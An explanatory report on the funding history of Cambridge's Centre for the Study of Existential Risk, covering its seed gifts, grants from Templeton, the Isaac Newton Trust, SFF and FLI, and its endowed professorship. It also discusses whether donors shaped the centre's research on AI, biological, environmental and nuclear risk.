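# How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Is Funded

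## How did CSER get started without a research grant?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that works on biological, environmental and AI risks, and on how to manage extreme technological risk in general. Three people founded it in 2012: Huw Price, then Cambridge's Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society; and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype. CSER's *About us* page lists fourteen full-time staff. Since 2023 the centre has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside two other centres that work on AI.

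CSER uses "existential risk" to mean a threat that might wipe out humanity or "permanently and drastically reduce our potential for future flourishing". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed CSER in its early years and became its executive director, gave this definition in an interview with the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which funds research on many subjects. One example is an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs. The definition also includes a collapse that some people survive but from which humanity can never recover.

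### The kinds of money

Seed funding is early money for setting up an organisation and seeking larger grants. A project grant pays for a specified piece of research over a fixed period, and researchers usually compete for it. In Britain the main public source is the seven research councils, which put about £2 billion into open competitions of this sort in 2023–24, according to King's College London's *Understanding universities' costs* (2025).

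Project grants can leave a centre without enough money for support staff. By the summer of 2016 CSER had eight researchers and enough money for most of its plans until mid-2018, but it was short of administrators and project managers because most of its grants did not allow it to hire any. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2016) therefore placed a high value on "unconstrained" funds in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update*. Such money is usually called general support, and the recipient may spend it on any part of its work.

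Matching funds come on condition that others also give, or in proportion to what they give, so a small gift can bring in a larger one. An endowment is capital that a university invests so that the returns pay for something permanently, such as a professorship. If the fund pays out 4% a year, a post that costs £100,000 a year needs an endowment of £2.5 million.

### A centre with advisers and no office

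The University of Cambridge announced the project on 25 November 2012 as a proposal for a centre. Price had met Tallinn, a Skype engineer, by chance, and was struck to hear that on gloomier days Tallinn considered heart disease and cancer less likely to kill him than an accident involving AI. Price had then introduced him to Rees, who had published a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. By the time of the announcement, well-known academics were already signing up as advisers, but the project had no premises or long-term funding.

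Price said Cambridge could give the subject "academic respectability". He conceded that it sounded like science fiction, and thought it an extra danger if serious researchers avoided it for that reason.

By the summer of 2013, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) had agreed to house CSER and provide logistical support. Ó hÉigeartaigh became acting manager while keeping his job at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. CSER used Tallinn's seed gift to buy out a fraction of his time. This was the centre's first expense, and a large part of his job as manager was to raise more money.

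### The failed bids

CSER's main hope was a grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research. In January 2013 Price, Rees, Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta asked it to fund "A New Science of Existential Risk", a five-year programme large enough to employ CSER's first research team. The bid got through two rounds. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh expected to be hiring by the next spring if the last round went well.

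CSER reported that the European Research Council had ranked its bid highly but turned it down in the final round. An application that autumn to Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council was also unsuccessful.

In the comments under his post, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the European bid "a long shot" because CSER was asking for a lot of money for something that is not a "traditional" academic discipline. He gave no separate reason for the British bid.

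This is an applicant's account of his own rejection, and it does not separate two explanations, the price and the novelty of the field. The low success rate may explain more than either. The date of the bid and its four joint applicants suggest that it went to the ERC's Synergy scheme. If so, it was in a round with just under 450 applications for 13 awards, according to Horizon 2020 Projects' *ERC 2013 achievements*. With a success rate of about 3%, a bid in a conventional subject would probably have failed too.

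The ERC was also willing to fund work on the topic. In August 2015 it gave Bostrom €2 million to study how people should prepare for speculative but potentially catastrophic threats, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015). His request was smaller than the 2013 bid, had one lead applicant, and relied on decision theory, an established field. Novelty may still have hurt the 2013 bid, but it did not make funding impossible.

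### What the first donors gave

*A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) gives the best account of CSER's early funding. It consists of Nick Beckstead's notes on a phone call, which the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy later put on its website. Beckstead worked at FHI and warned readers that he might have been too lenient towards both FHI and CSER, but the sums are simple enough that this hardly matters.

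Tallinn had given £60,000, which covered part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, travel for the founders, a little administrative help in Cambridge, the website and some workshops. A further £24,000 let Ó hÉigeartaigh move to Cambridge and work there four days a week. CSER also had a promise of £50,000 a year, which it expected to last three years. It wanted to spend this on a postdoctoral researcher if it could raise another £20,000 a year. Beckstead did not record who gave the £24,000 or who promised the £50,000 a year.

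The total was £234,000, of which £150,000 had been promised but not yet paid. The University of Cambridge's research office warns departments that a donor's commitment to pay is harder to enforce than a funder's contract.

CSER named two sponsors who added to Tallinn's gift, but didn't say how much they gave. Matt Wage worked in finance and was a member of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good. Victoria Elenowitz ran Golden Seeds, a New York fund that invests in start-ups, and had worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. Only Wage had an obvious link to EA. Their money was meant to support a year of workshops, lectures, grant-writing, networking and media work. These activities seem to match the £24,000 better than the postdoc money, but neither source connects the sponsors to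 a sum.

Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, from the winter of 2018, put Tallinn's "initial outlay" higher, at close to $200,000. That is about double the £60,000, which was worth about $100,000 at the exchange rate in Beckstead's notes. Adding the £24,000, on the guess that it was also Tallinn's, brings the total only to about $140,000.

The most likely explanation is that the magazine counted gifts Tallinn made after April 2014, though no source confirms this. The same article gives running totals for other groups he supported, and the magazine could easily have described a running total for CSER as an "initial outlay". The £60,000 figure is better for the start-up period because it comes from the man who was spending the money at the time. Tallinn's later giving, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI),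 is separate from this start-up funding.

### What the money could and could not buy

Beckstead asked what CSER would do with three different amounts of extra funding.

| Extra funding | What CSER would do with it |
|---|---|
| £60,000 to £100,000 | Add £20,000 a year to the promised £50,000 and hire one postdoc; hire an assistant project manager for a year (£25,000 to £35,000); pay for more workshops and travel (£10,000 to £20,000 a year) |
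| £1.5 million to £2 million | Hire a full-time director, four postdocs and a half-time administrator for three years |
| About £5 million | Hire a full-time director, eight or nine postdocs, a project manager and an administrator |

According to the same notes, employing a researcher at Oxford cost about £55,000 a year for salary, national insurance, pension, office rent and bare essentials. Travel, workshops and a share of the support staff brought the total to about £77,000. Costs at Cambridge were probably similar, since CSER estimated £70,000 a year for its own postdoc.

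At those prices, Tallinn's £60,000 would have employed one researcher for thirteen months, or nine months with travel and support included. The full £234,000 would have paid for three or four researcher-years. Employing four postdocs for three years takes twelve researcher-years, which would have cost roughly £660,000 to £920,000, excluding a director's salary. Popular Science's higher figure for Tallinn's contribution would add only about one researcher-year.

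Ó hÉigeartaigh thought CSER needed a full-time coordinator and at least a couple of postdocs to get started. He thought one postdoc working alone for a few years would be a poor test of the idea, and that it made more sense to spend the seed money on looking for a grant. By April 2014, CSER was preparing an application to a major foundation for £1.5 million.

A foundation that typically paid half the cost of a project had expressed interest, so CSER could also put small gifts towards the other half of the first year's cost. £60,000 in donations might then bring in another £60,000.

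The £5 million option was the programme from a large bid that CSER had recently made, presumably the European one. The bid was ambitious for a centre with no research staff. Spread over five years, £5 million is about $1.6 million a year, while FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, each had a budget of about $1.1 million a year. Open Philanthropy named those two as the largest groups working on global catastrophic risks in general.

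### Overheads

Universities use an overhead charge to recover the costs of supporting a researcher, such as buildings, equipment and payroll staff. *Understanding Low Levels of FEC Cost Recovery on UKRI grants* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2025) explains that applicants to the UK research councils must price their projects at "full economic cost", which includes these overheads, and that the councils typically pay 80% of that price, leaving the university to cover the rest.

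Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that Oxford could usually waive full economic costing for posts funded by philanthropists, though it still took an £8,000 infrastructure charge and the office rent. He did not say why Oxford allowed this, but two reasons seem likely. Full costing was required for council-funded posts, but private donors don't have to accept it. Oxford also has the building whether or not it adds another post, so if it wants the research, it may prefer a discounted post to none.

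Universities are also used to doing research at a loss. According to the Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), those in England and Northern Ireland recovered 69.8% of the full cost of research council projects and 55.8% of the cost of projects for UK charities in 2024–25, and covered the rest from other income. The state makes up a little of the shortfall. Research England's *2026 to 2027 grant data tables* show £26.1 million in charity support for Cambridge, though this presumably helps less with research paid for by an individual donor.

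Cambridge's written policy was stricter than the practice Ó hÉigeartaigh described at Oxford. Since August 2003 the University of Cambridge has charged donation accounts an overhead of 30% of pay, which is £12,000 a year for a postdoc whose pay costs £40,000. It considers exceptions case by case. In guidance about services to charities, the university reasonably argues that these costs are real and that by not charging them it subsidises other organisations out of its own limited funds. If Cambridge did make an exception for CSER, the waiver was a contribution from the university that would not appear in any list of donors.

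### Why not just ask Tallinn?

A reader of Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2013 post found it strange that the organisers did not put in their own money or time. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that they did, but that Price and Rees were not rich enough to fund a research centre and Tallinn was already supporting several other organisations. He added that a centre with outside funding, particularly from "respected academic funding bodies", probably looks more reputable than one funded mainly by its organisers.

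This was a sensible worry, given what Price wanted from Cambridge. Other academics could take a council grant as evidence that reviewers with no stake in the centre thought its work worth funding, whereas Tallinn's money showed only that a founder believed in it, which everyone already knew. FHI's example offered some encouragement, since more than 80% of its £700,000 budget came from industry and academic funders. But CSER wanted council money partly to make the field respectable, and according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, it failed to get that money partly because the field lacked standing.

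CSER overcame its lack of a research grant in 2015 with money from other funders. In March it advertised for up to four postdocs (CSER, 2015), and the first started in September, a month before the first grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation began.

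## Who has paid for CSER since 2015?

CSER's largest research grants with published amounts came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF). The first was $2,744,668 for "Managing Extreme Technological Risk", a project that Huw Price directed from October 2015 to September 2018. The project aimed to work out what studying and managing such risks requires, put some of that into practice, and draw more academics and policymakers into the field. TWCF filed the grant under "Other Charitable Purposes".

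The grant came to about £600,000 a year at the October 2015 exchange rate. At CSER's estimate of £70,000 per postdoc, this would have paid for eight, and CSER had eight researchers by the summer of 2016. The match is partly coincidence, because at least one postdoc started before the grant did and a project has other costs, but it gives some idea of how much the early centre relied on Templeton.

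A second grant, of $1,606,435, ran from December 2019 to November 2022, with Martin Rees as director. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes the first project as a pilot. The new one was to develop forecasting tools, write policy proposals and find people in government and industry who would use the research. The second grant was worth about $535,000 a year, compared with $915,000 for the first, and started fourteen months after the first ended. CSER therefore needed other money to cover the gap and any staff the smaller grant could no longer fund.

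### Cambridge's grant and the matching gifts

Some of that money came from inside Cambridge. In March 2018, six months before the first Templeton project ended, the Isaac Newton Trust, a local charity, agreed to give CSER £668,145 over five years towards salaries, according to its *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018). This was more than the other thirteen grants from that meeting combined. The Trust's *Strategic Awards prior to 2019-20* describes the award as money for postdoctoral fellows. Spread evenly, it came to about £134,000 a year, enough for just under two postdocs at £70,000 each.

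Trinity College founded the Isaac Newton Trust in 1988 to support research and education at the university. Almost all of the Trust's money still comes from Trinity or from its own investments.

CSER was lucky with its timing. In 2015 the Isaac Newton Trust's trustees decided that they were holding too much unspent income, and began to offer "strategic" grants of up to £1 million over five years. According to the Trust's *Annual Report* for 2018–19, by mid-2019 they had spent so much that the remaining investments only just covered existing promises. Trinity was then giving the Trust £1.5 million a year, so a grant of CSER's size would have taken nearly half of a year's donation.

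A department needed the head of one of the university's Schools (its groups of faculties) or, for interdisciplinary work, a pro-vice-chancellor to put forward its bid for one of these grants. So somebody senior at Cambridge probably chose to back CSER, which is a better sign of its standing than the offer of a home at CRASSH was.

The Trust usually asks the recipient to find matching funds, mostly from outside Cambridge. *Fundraising Success*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes, reported that philanthropists and foundations had provided the match. Together with new and renewed grants, this would pay for the centre's research from 2019 to 2024. Rhodes was taking over from Ó hÉigeartaigh as executive director, and they described CSER as no longer a "start-up".

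They thanked ten donors by name. Besides the Isaac Newton Trust and TWCF, these were:

- the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the charity of the Cambridge technology investor Hermann Hauser and his wife Pamela Raspe
- the Blavatnik Family Foundation, the charity of the businessman Len Blavatnik
- the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment
- Ahren Innovation Capital, a venture capital firm
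- Luke Ding, an individual donor
- the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on existential risk and makes grants
- the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI)
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)

Only FLI, BERI and SFF have reducing existential risk as a stated purpose.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes gave no amounts and did not explain which gifts counted towards the match. The Trust has not published the matching ratio, but if it required a pound for every pound, the matching gifts came to at least another £668,145. The match may not have increased giving, because CSER may have been able to count gifts it would have received anyway.

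### Jaan Tallinn's several channels

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications, and a changing group of assessors recommends grants, which donors then fund. Tallinn is the main donor. His priorities guide the assessors, but they can recommend work outside those priorities.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists three general-support grants to CSER: $40,000 and $50,000 in the second half of 2019, and $145,000 in the first half of 2021. They total $235,000, which is consistent with the figure of "over $200,000" by June 2022 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists.

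SFF has listed no grant to CSER by name since 2021, though it expects to distribute $63.64 million from its main 2026 round. In the same round in which CSER received $145,000, David Krueger's research group at Cambridge received $1 million.

In 2024 SFF also recommended $280,000 for AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), a programme that CSER started with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and that Ó hÉigeartaigh had come to lead. CSER may well have benefited from this grant, but SFF listed only the university as the recipient, so the grant should be counted separately from CSER's own. The same applies to the $16,000 that Tallinn gave in 2024 to top up a personal scholarship for Haydn Belfield, who had worked as an academic project manager at CSER.

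Tallinn's money can be hard to trace because it may pass through several organisations before it reaches CSER. He gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In 2019 BERI used about $2 million of his donations to start SFF. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose holder recommends where the money should go. It sent $50,000 for CSER from this fund to Cambridge in America, the university's US fundraising arm. Money from a single gift could therefore appear in records under Tallinn, BERI, SFF and Cambridge in America. By 2021 SFF was recommending grants directly from Tallinn, and it named him as the source of the $145,000. CSER's acknowledgements for 2019 to 2024 include BERI and SFF but not Tallinn.

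Some of Tallinn's money probably also passed through Founders Pledge, a charity that handles donations for entrepreneurs. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, an entry in Grantable's database of grants, lists a 2022 payment of $318,000 from Founders Pledge to BERI for two university collaborations. SFF recommended grants from Tallinn of $150,000 and $168,000 for the same two collaborations that year, which also total $318,000. Founders Pledge made another payment to BERI in 2021, partly for CSER. SFF recommended $37,000 from Tallinn for BERI's work with CSER that year, so these are probably the same money too. Adding up the public records without checking for this would count some of Tallinn's gifts twice.

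### Services from BERI

BERI, a US charity founded in 2017, seems to have helped CSER mostly by providing services. It does free administrative and technical work for university research groups. Because it is outside the universities, it can hire people and buy things faster than they can. This suited CSER, which was short of administrators.

SFF recommended $20,000 in 2020 and $37,000 in 2021 for BERI's collaboration with CSER. BERI received this money, so CSER presumably got $57,000 worth of help rather than cash. BERI also made cash grants in its early years, and CSER may have received one.

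Some evidence suggests that the services mattered. In January 2022 BERI asked 58 people at its fourteen university collaborations what difference it had made, and 28 replied. On average, they thought that 35% of the projects it helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have taken more time or effort. The sample is skewed in BERI's favour, since people who like the free help they get are more likely to answer a survey about it. The answers were anonymous, so they don't show how much BERI helped CSER in particular.

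By July 2022, BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, $1.6 million from SFF and about $5 million from others, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Tallinn and SFF together gave about half of the total. According to BERI's *Transparency*, an entry in its donor list may name the person who controls a foundation instead of the legal donor, and BERI leaves out the names of donors who have not agreed to appear.

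### Grantmakers that funded CSER's neighbours

Three large funders in effective altruism are missing from CSER's list of thanks: Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. None is known to have given CSER a grant directly, though all three gave to BERI. The Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed until the exchange collapsed in 2022, gave BERI $100,000. The Long-Term Future Fund gave BERI $14,838 in March 2017, soon after the fund opened, according to EA Funds' *March 2017* (2017). BERI may have spent a little of this money on services for CSER.

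Open Philanthropy's grants to the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative are easy to mistake for grants to CSER because the two groups have very similar names. Open Philanthropy recommended $509,543 for the Initiative, which ran a summer research programme for students. It also recommended £661,720 (about $822,620) for a later version of the programme under another name, according to Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*. Counting these grants as CSER's would add $1.3 million to its income from existential-risk funders and roughly double the published total.

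### A director for five years

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced a $1 million grant for CSER on 5 July 2023. According to FLI's *University of Cambridge* (2023), its support "over the last year" had let CSER fund a five-year post for its next director, Matthew Connelly, who was due to start that month. FLI added that CSER could not have recruited a director "of this caliber" without FLI's help.

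The $1 million is probably the money for the director's post, because FLI described the post in its entry for the grant and mentioned no other sum. The amount is also about right. At the July 2023 exchange rate, $1 million over five years was about £157,000 a year, which would cover a senior professor's salary, pension and national insurance. The words "over the last year" might mean that an earlier gift paid for part of the post, and CSER had already thanked FLI for its support from 2019. But only one amount has been published, and it should be counted once.

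Tallinn's money had also reached FLI. SFF lists at least $630,000 for FLI in 2019 and 2020, either from Tallinn or from SFF's own account. But FLI has other donors and decides where its money goes, so this doesn't make the 2023 grant Tallinn's.

### An endowed professorship

Carl Feinberg, who made his fortune in software for global markets, has since endowed a permanent post at CSER, the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. According to the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*, Feinberg also gives money to theoretical physics and is a friend of Rees, who introduced him to the centre. The university describes the endowment as "multi-million-dollar" but has not published the amount. If the chair costs about as much as the director's post, an endowment that pays out 4% a year would need to be roughly £3.9 million, or about $5 million.

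The university's article about the gift is undated, but it was published in March 2024 at the earliest. It says that S.M. Amadae, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, joined as director "in March", and Connelly, whom it calls the "former" director, only started in July 2023. Feinberg discussed the idea with Rees and Connelly, and these talks probably began while Connelly was in charge.

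Connelly therefore left well before the end of the five years that FLI had made possible. What happened to the rest of the money is not public. CSER may have used it to pay Amadae, since the grant was for a director's post and did not obviously depend on who held it. There is no sign that the new professorship pays for the director, and the university's article does not name a first holder.

Rees saw the gift as a step towards making CSER a permanent part of the university. Amadae called it "a springboard" and hoped to raise more support on the same scale. An endowed chair gives CSER one permanent professor but does not pay for the postdocs who do much of a research centre's work. A project grant of the same size might have paid for a whole team for a few years.

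### Teaching, and the position in 2026

Teaching could give CSER a steadier income than grants do. Cambridge now offers a master's degree (MPhil) in Global Risk and Resilience, which brings in student fees every year and needs lecturers for as long as it runs. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy lists an Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience among CSER's staff. Assistant professors at Cambridge usually hold university teaching posts, while research associates more often depend on a particular grant.

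It isn't clear how much of the fee income, if any, reaches CSER. Universities often collect fees centrally and then share them out, and any share for CSER may first pass through the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which CSER joined in 2023. It is also harder to tell who benefits from a gift now that the two centres behind AI:FAR both belong to the institute.

CSER still needs donations. In autumn 2026, the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* invited the public to give by card or direct debit and asked larger donors to contact a fundraiser. CSER's *Support us* lists workshops, visiting experts, public events and postdocs as uses for gifts. Both Templeton projects are over, and the Isaac Newton Trust's five years should be as well. That leaves the professorship, whatever remains of FLI's money for a director, any teaching income, and gifts and grants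 whose amounts nobody has published.

### Adding up the published amounts

| Date or period | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 to September 2018 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | "Managing Extreme Technological Risk" |
| Agreed March 2018, for five years | Isaac Newton Trust | £668,145 | Postdoc salaries |
| 2019 to 2024 | Hauser-Raspe, Blavatnik and Grantham foundations, Ahren Innovation Capital, Luke Ding | Not published | Research programmes; some gifts were matching funds |
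| 2019 to 2024 | FLI and BERI (any money apart from the rows below) | Not published | Research programmes; some gifts may have been matching funds |
| 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $40,000 and $50,000 | General support |
| December 2019 to November 2022 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 | "A Science of Global Risk" |
| 2020 and 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid to BERI | $20,000 and $37,000 | BERI's collaboration with CSER |
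| 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $145,000 | General support |
| Published July 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $1,000,000 | Probably the five-year director's post |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $280,000 | AI:FAR, a joint programme |
| Announced after March 2024 | Carl Feinberg | "Multi-million-dollar", exact sum not published | Endowed professorship |

TWCF's two grants total $4.35 million. Existential-risk funders gave $1.29 million, or $1.57 million including the AI:FAR grant. The Isaac Newton Trust's grant was worth about $0.94 million at the March 2018 exchange rate. TWCF provided about 66% of the funding for which amounts are published, existential-risk funders 20% and the Trust 14%, excluding the AI:FAR grant and Feinberg's endowment.

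These figures are not shares of CSER's budget, mainly because foundations tend to publish their grants and private donors often don't, so the total probably overstates TWCF's share. At least five of the donors that CSER thanked have no published amount, and neither do any direct gifts from Tallinn after 2015. The total also leaves out the university's own contribution, such as office space or a discount on overheads. Feinberg's endowment can't simply be added, because CSER can spend only the returns. A $5 million fund would make him the largest single donor, but at 4% it would pay out only $200,000 a year.

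Even so, existential-risk funders would need to have given CSER nearly $2.8 million in unpublished gifts to match TWCF. That is possible over a decade, but it is almost twice the total of their published grants, including those for AI:FAR.

TWCF's lead also comes almost entirely from its first grant. TWCF has given $1.61 million since December 2019, while existential-risk funders have given $1.2 million since 2020, or $1.48 million if AI:FAR is included. The second Templeton project ended in November 2022, and every grant with a published amount since then has come from FLI or SFF.

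## Did funders shape what CSER studied?

Funders decided what some of CSER's posts were for, but there is little sign that they chose the centre's subjects. CSER was interested in AI, biotechnology and the environment before it had any large grants, and a decade later it was still working on all three, and on nuclear weapons.

A funder can choose the topic by commissioning a report or inviting bids on it. A contract or call for proposals that came before the researchers' own interest would be evidence of this. More often, researchers propose several things and the funder pays for some of them. Rejected proposals would show this, and so would gifts restricted to one part of the centre's work. Researchers may also guess what a funder likes and propose only that. This is the hardest kind of influence to detect, because a calculated application looks much like a sincere one, though early drafts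 or private emails might reveal it.

The clearest case of a funder setting the topic is a pair of reports from 2019. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, commissioned CSER to write about the international governance of catastrophic risks and what drives those risks, according to *Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's statement of CSER's impact for the 2021 national research assessment. In spring 2024, CSER announced that Alexandru Marcoci had won money from an Open Philanthropy programme on testing AI agents. Open Philanthropy had chosen that subject too, but the award was for one project, not for running the centre.

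### Templeton's two grants

The Templeton World Charity Foundation seems to have backed a plan that CSER already had. The applicants probably wrote the foundation's description of the 2015 project, since "we" in it means the researchers. They named AI and biotechnology as technologies that might give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm, and said AI might take that power out of human hands altogether. Price and Tallinn were already worried about AI before they founded the centre.

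The plan was loose. The researchers would start with a rough model of what it takes to study and manage extreme technological risk, try out parts of it, and learn from what failed. They promised scientific papers, best practices for reducing risk and a larger community of people who understood the problem.

CSER's work in those years fits the project's aims well, but the aims were so broad that almost anything CSER did about technology would have matched them. In 2018 Shahar Avin, Martin Rees and others published a classification of global catastrophic risks, and CSER and Oxford's FHI produced a report on malicious uses of AI. By 2021 CSER had held two international conferences and more than 35 expert workshops. After the grant ended, it kept the project's title, "Managing Extreme Technological Risks", as the name of one of its four research areas.

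CSER also did work that the description of Templeton's grant doesn't cover. In 2017 Partha Dasgupta, who chaired its management board, helped organise a workshop on biological extinction with the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences. Templeton may not have paid for any of it, but the grant evidently didn't confine the centre to technology.

The second grant, which Templeton made in 2019, was for "A Science of Global Risk". CSER had made a failed European bid for "A New Science of Existential Risk" in 2013, so Templeton is unlikely to have thought of the idea. But the new title dropped the word "existential", and the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Can an integrated science of global risk safeguard humanity’s long-term future?* gives pandemics, biodiversity loss and the malicious use of AI as examples. CSER may have softened the language for a general foundation, which would be a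 small case of guessing what the funder wanted. Or its researchers may have come to prefer the broader term, which is close to the one in their 2018 classification.

The link between this Templeton grant and particular jobs is documented. Templeton wanted rigorous research that would lead to policy and reach people outside universities. CSER hired Lara Mani to test ways of communicating global risk, Clarissa Rios Rojas to work on public policy, and Catherine Richards as a part-time assistant to Rees (CSER, 2020).

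Mani's later research was less predictable. Her doctorate was on using video games to teach people in the Eastern Caribbean about volcanoes, and at CSER she became one of its main researchers on volcanic risk. In 2021 she and two colleagues published a paper on how fairly modest eruptions could cause a global catastrophe by hitting shipping lanes, undersea cables and other infrastructure near known volcanoes. Templeton had funded a communication post, and CSER developed a volcano programme largely because it hired Mani to fill it.

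### Environmental and biological risk

Only the timing connects CSER's environmental research to the Grantham Foundation, the most obvious donor. The foundation supported CSER's research from 2019, but neither organisation has said publicly which work the gift paid for. Ellen Quigley's research on how large investors can reduce climate and biodiversity risks is a plausible candidate, since Jeremy Grantham made his money as an investor. However, the only funder of her post that CSER (2019) identified was a centre at Cambridge's business school, which shared the cost.

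CSER's environmental work began before the gift. Dasgupta co-organised a workshop at the Vatican in May 2014, before CSER had hired any postdocs, and the resulting report partly informed the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the environment.

Some effective altruists would have preferred CSER not to study biodiversity. In the comments under CSER's 2019 report, a reader called John argued that biodiversity loss posed a negligible risk to humanity, because the benefits people get from ecosystems depend mostly on local conditions. When Polynesian settlers wiped out many of Hawaii's species, for example, this did almost no harm to ecosystems elsewhere. He thought Dasgupta's influence made CSER's focus on biodiversity more harmful, because politicians have little attention for existential risk and might give it to the wrong problem.

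Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then co-director, conceded much of this. He said he knew of nobody who thought, on current evidence, that biodiversity loss could directly cause an existential catastrophe. But he argued that it might worsen other risks, and that governments that found CSER's people useful on familiar problems would be more willing to listen to them about unfamiliar ones. He added that biodiversity was a small part of CSER's portfolio and that the professor leading the work was not supported by a grant.

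CSER's continued work on biodiversity is only weak evidence that it did not trim its programme to please existential-risk donors. Biodiversity was an obvious thing to cut for that purpose, but the professor working on it needed no grant, so cutting it would have saved very little.

The evidence on biological risk is thinner. CSER worked with the Biosecurity Risk Initiative at St Catharine's College (BioRISC). Des Browne, a former defence secretary, was involved with BioRISC and spent about a day a week at CSER. He was also vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that also works on biosecurity. Browne said the partnership between BioRISC and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, to which CSER researchers contributed, had increased both groups' influence on biosecurity policy. This shows that the groups collaborated, but not who paid for CSER's part in the work. Biotechnology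 was already in the 2015 Templeton plan, so there is no need to assume that a later donor introduced it.

### Did existential-risk funders pull CSER towards AI?

It is difficult to test whether Jaan Tallinn's donations shaped what CSER studied, because he was also a founder. His fear of an AI accident helped bring CSER into existence, so it would probably have had some of its interest in AI even if he had never given it money.

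CSER's publication lists suggest that AI donors were not directing its research, though later donors could still have increased the share of AI work. The 2019 report lists eleven publications, of which three are about AI, one about extreme temperatures and none about biological risk. The others include two papers on moral philosophy and a report on business-school rankings. The next year's list has several more papers on AI, but also a mathematical model of the Roman Empire's army and coinage, and a chapter on the debts of Japanese households after the 2011 tsunami.

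The CSER researcher Matthijs Maas gave the fullest description of the centre's later work in *a primer and some reflections on recent CSER work*, a talk he posted in April 2022. He sorted most of that work into four clusters: AI, biological risk, environmental collapse, and "meta" work on the methods and ethics of studying existential risk. CSER then had 28 people. Most of the talk is about AI, but Maas specialised in AI and estimated that he had covered less than half of the centre's work, so the talk can't be used to judge how much of that work fell into each cluster.

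The environmental cluster included research on how much climate change adds to the risk of a global catastrophe. Mani was also about to publish a paper with colleagues at Oxford on the ethics of "volcano engineering", or attempts to intervene in eruptions. By this time SFF had made all three of its general-support grants to CSER, and the centre was clearly still free to work on volcanoes. But Templeton was paying for Mani's post, so her work doesn't show that SFF's donors would have paid for it.

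CSER's AI work also had academic support. In 2019 it shared a researcher, Jess Whittlestone, with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, named after the Leverhulme Trust, a general research charity. The two centres' joint programme, AI:FAR, was already well established by the time of Maas's talk, two years before SFF recommended its grant to it.

That choice is still the best evidence of a pull towards AI, since SFF was no longer listing grants to CSER itself. Donors who cared most about AI could fund someone else, such as Krueger's group, without persuading CSER's volcano researchers to change subject. Over time, the AI researchers would find it easier to keep their jobs.

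FLI is a counterexample. It campaigns on AI, yet Connelly, the director it helped CSER to recruit, is a historian.

The news also gave CSER reason to pay more attention to AI. On 30 and 31 March 2023, CSER posted responses to the British government's plans for regulating AI and to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It also posted press coverage of safety tests on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before. Any centre that studied AI risk would have been busy that month, whoever funded it. A few days later, CSER reported on Mani's trip to a conference about defending the planet from asteroids.

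CSER also continued to cover nuclear weapons. It published *Haydn Belfield talks about the Hollywoodification of Nuclear Weapons* in May 2024, and in February 2026 it announced an online course on nuclear weapons the day before publishing a study of AI in universities, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of its homepage.

### Paying for only part of CSER

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher in effective altruism, thought most of CSER was not worth funding. For *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021), he skimmed the past work of the researchers on CSER's website and sorted them by whether they seemed "aligned" with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a priority. He judged about 5 to be aligned and 14 to be "unaligned or unproductive", and was unsure about 4.

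This was one person's quick judgement, and it combined two different complaints, so a productive climate scientist and an idle AI researcher would both have ended up in the group of 14. Commenters on the evaluation called it "almost unfairly subjective". Sempere later said that he had deliberately not averaged his view with that of CSER's leaders, who presumably knew more and thought the centre valuable.

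Sempere's disappointment matters more to the question of influence than whether he was right. He shared many of the priorities of existential-risk donors, so if they had been controlling CSER's agenda, he should have liked more of what he found.

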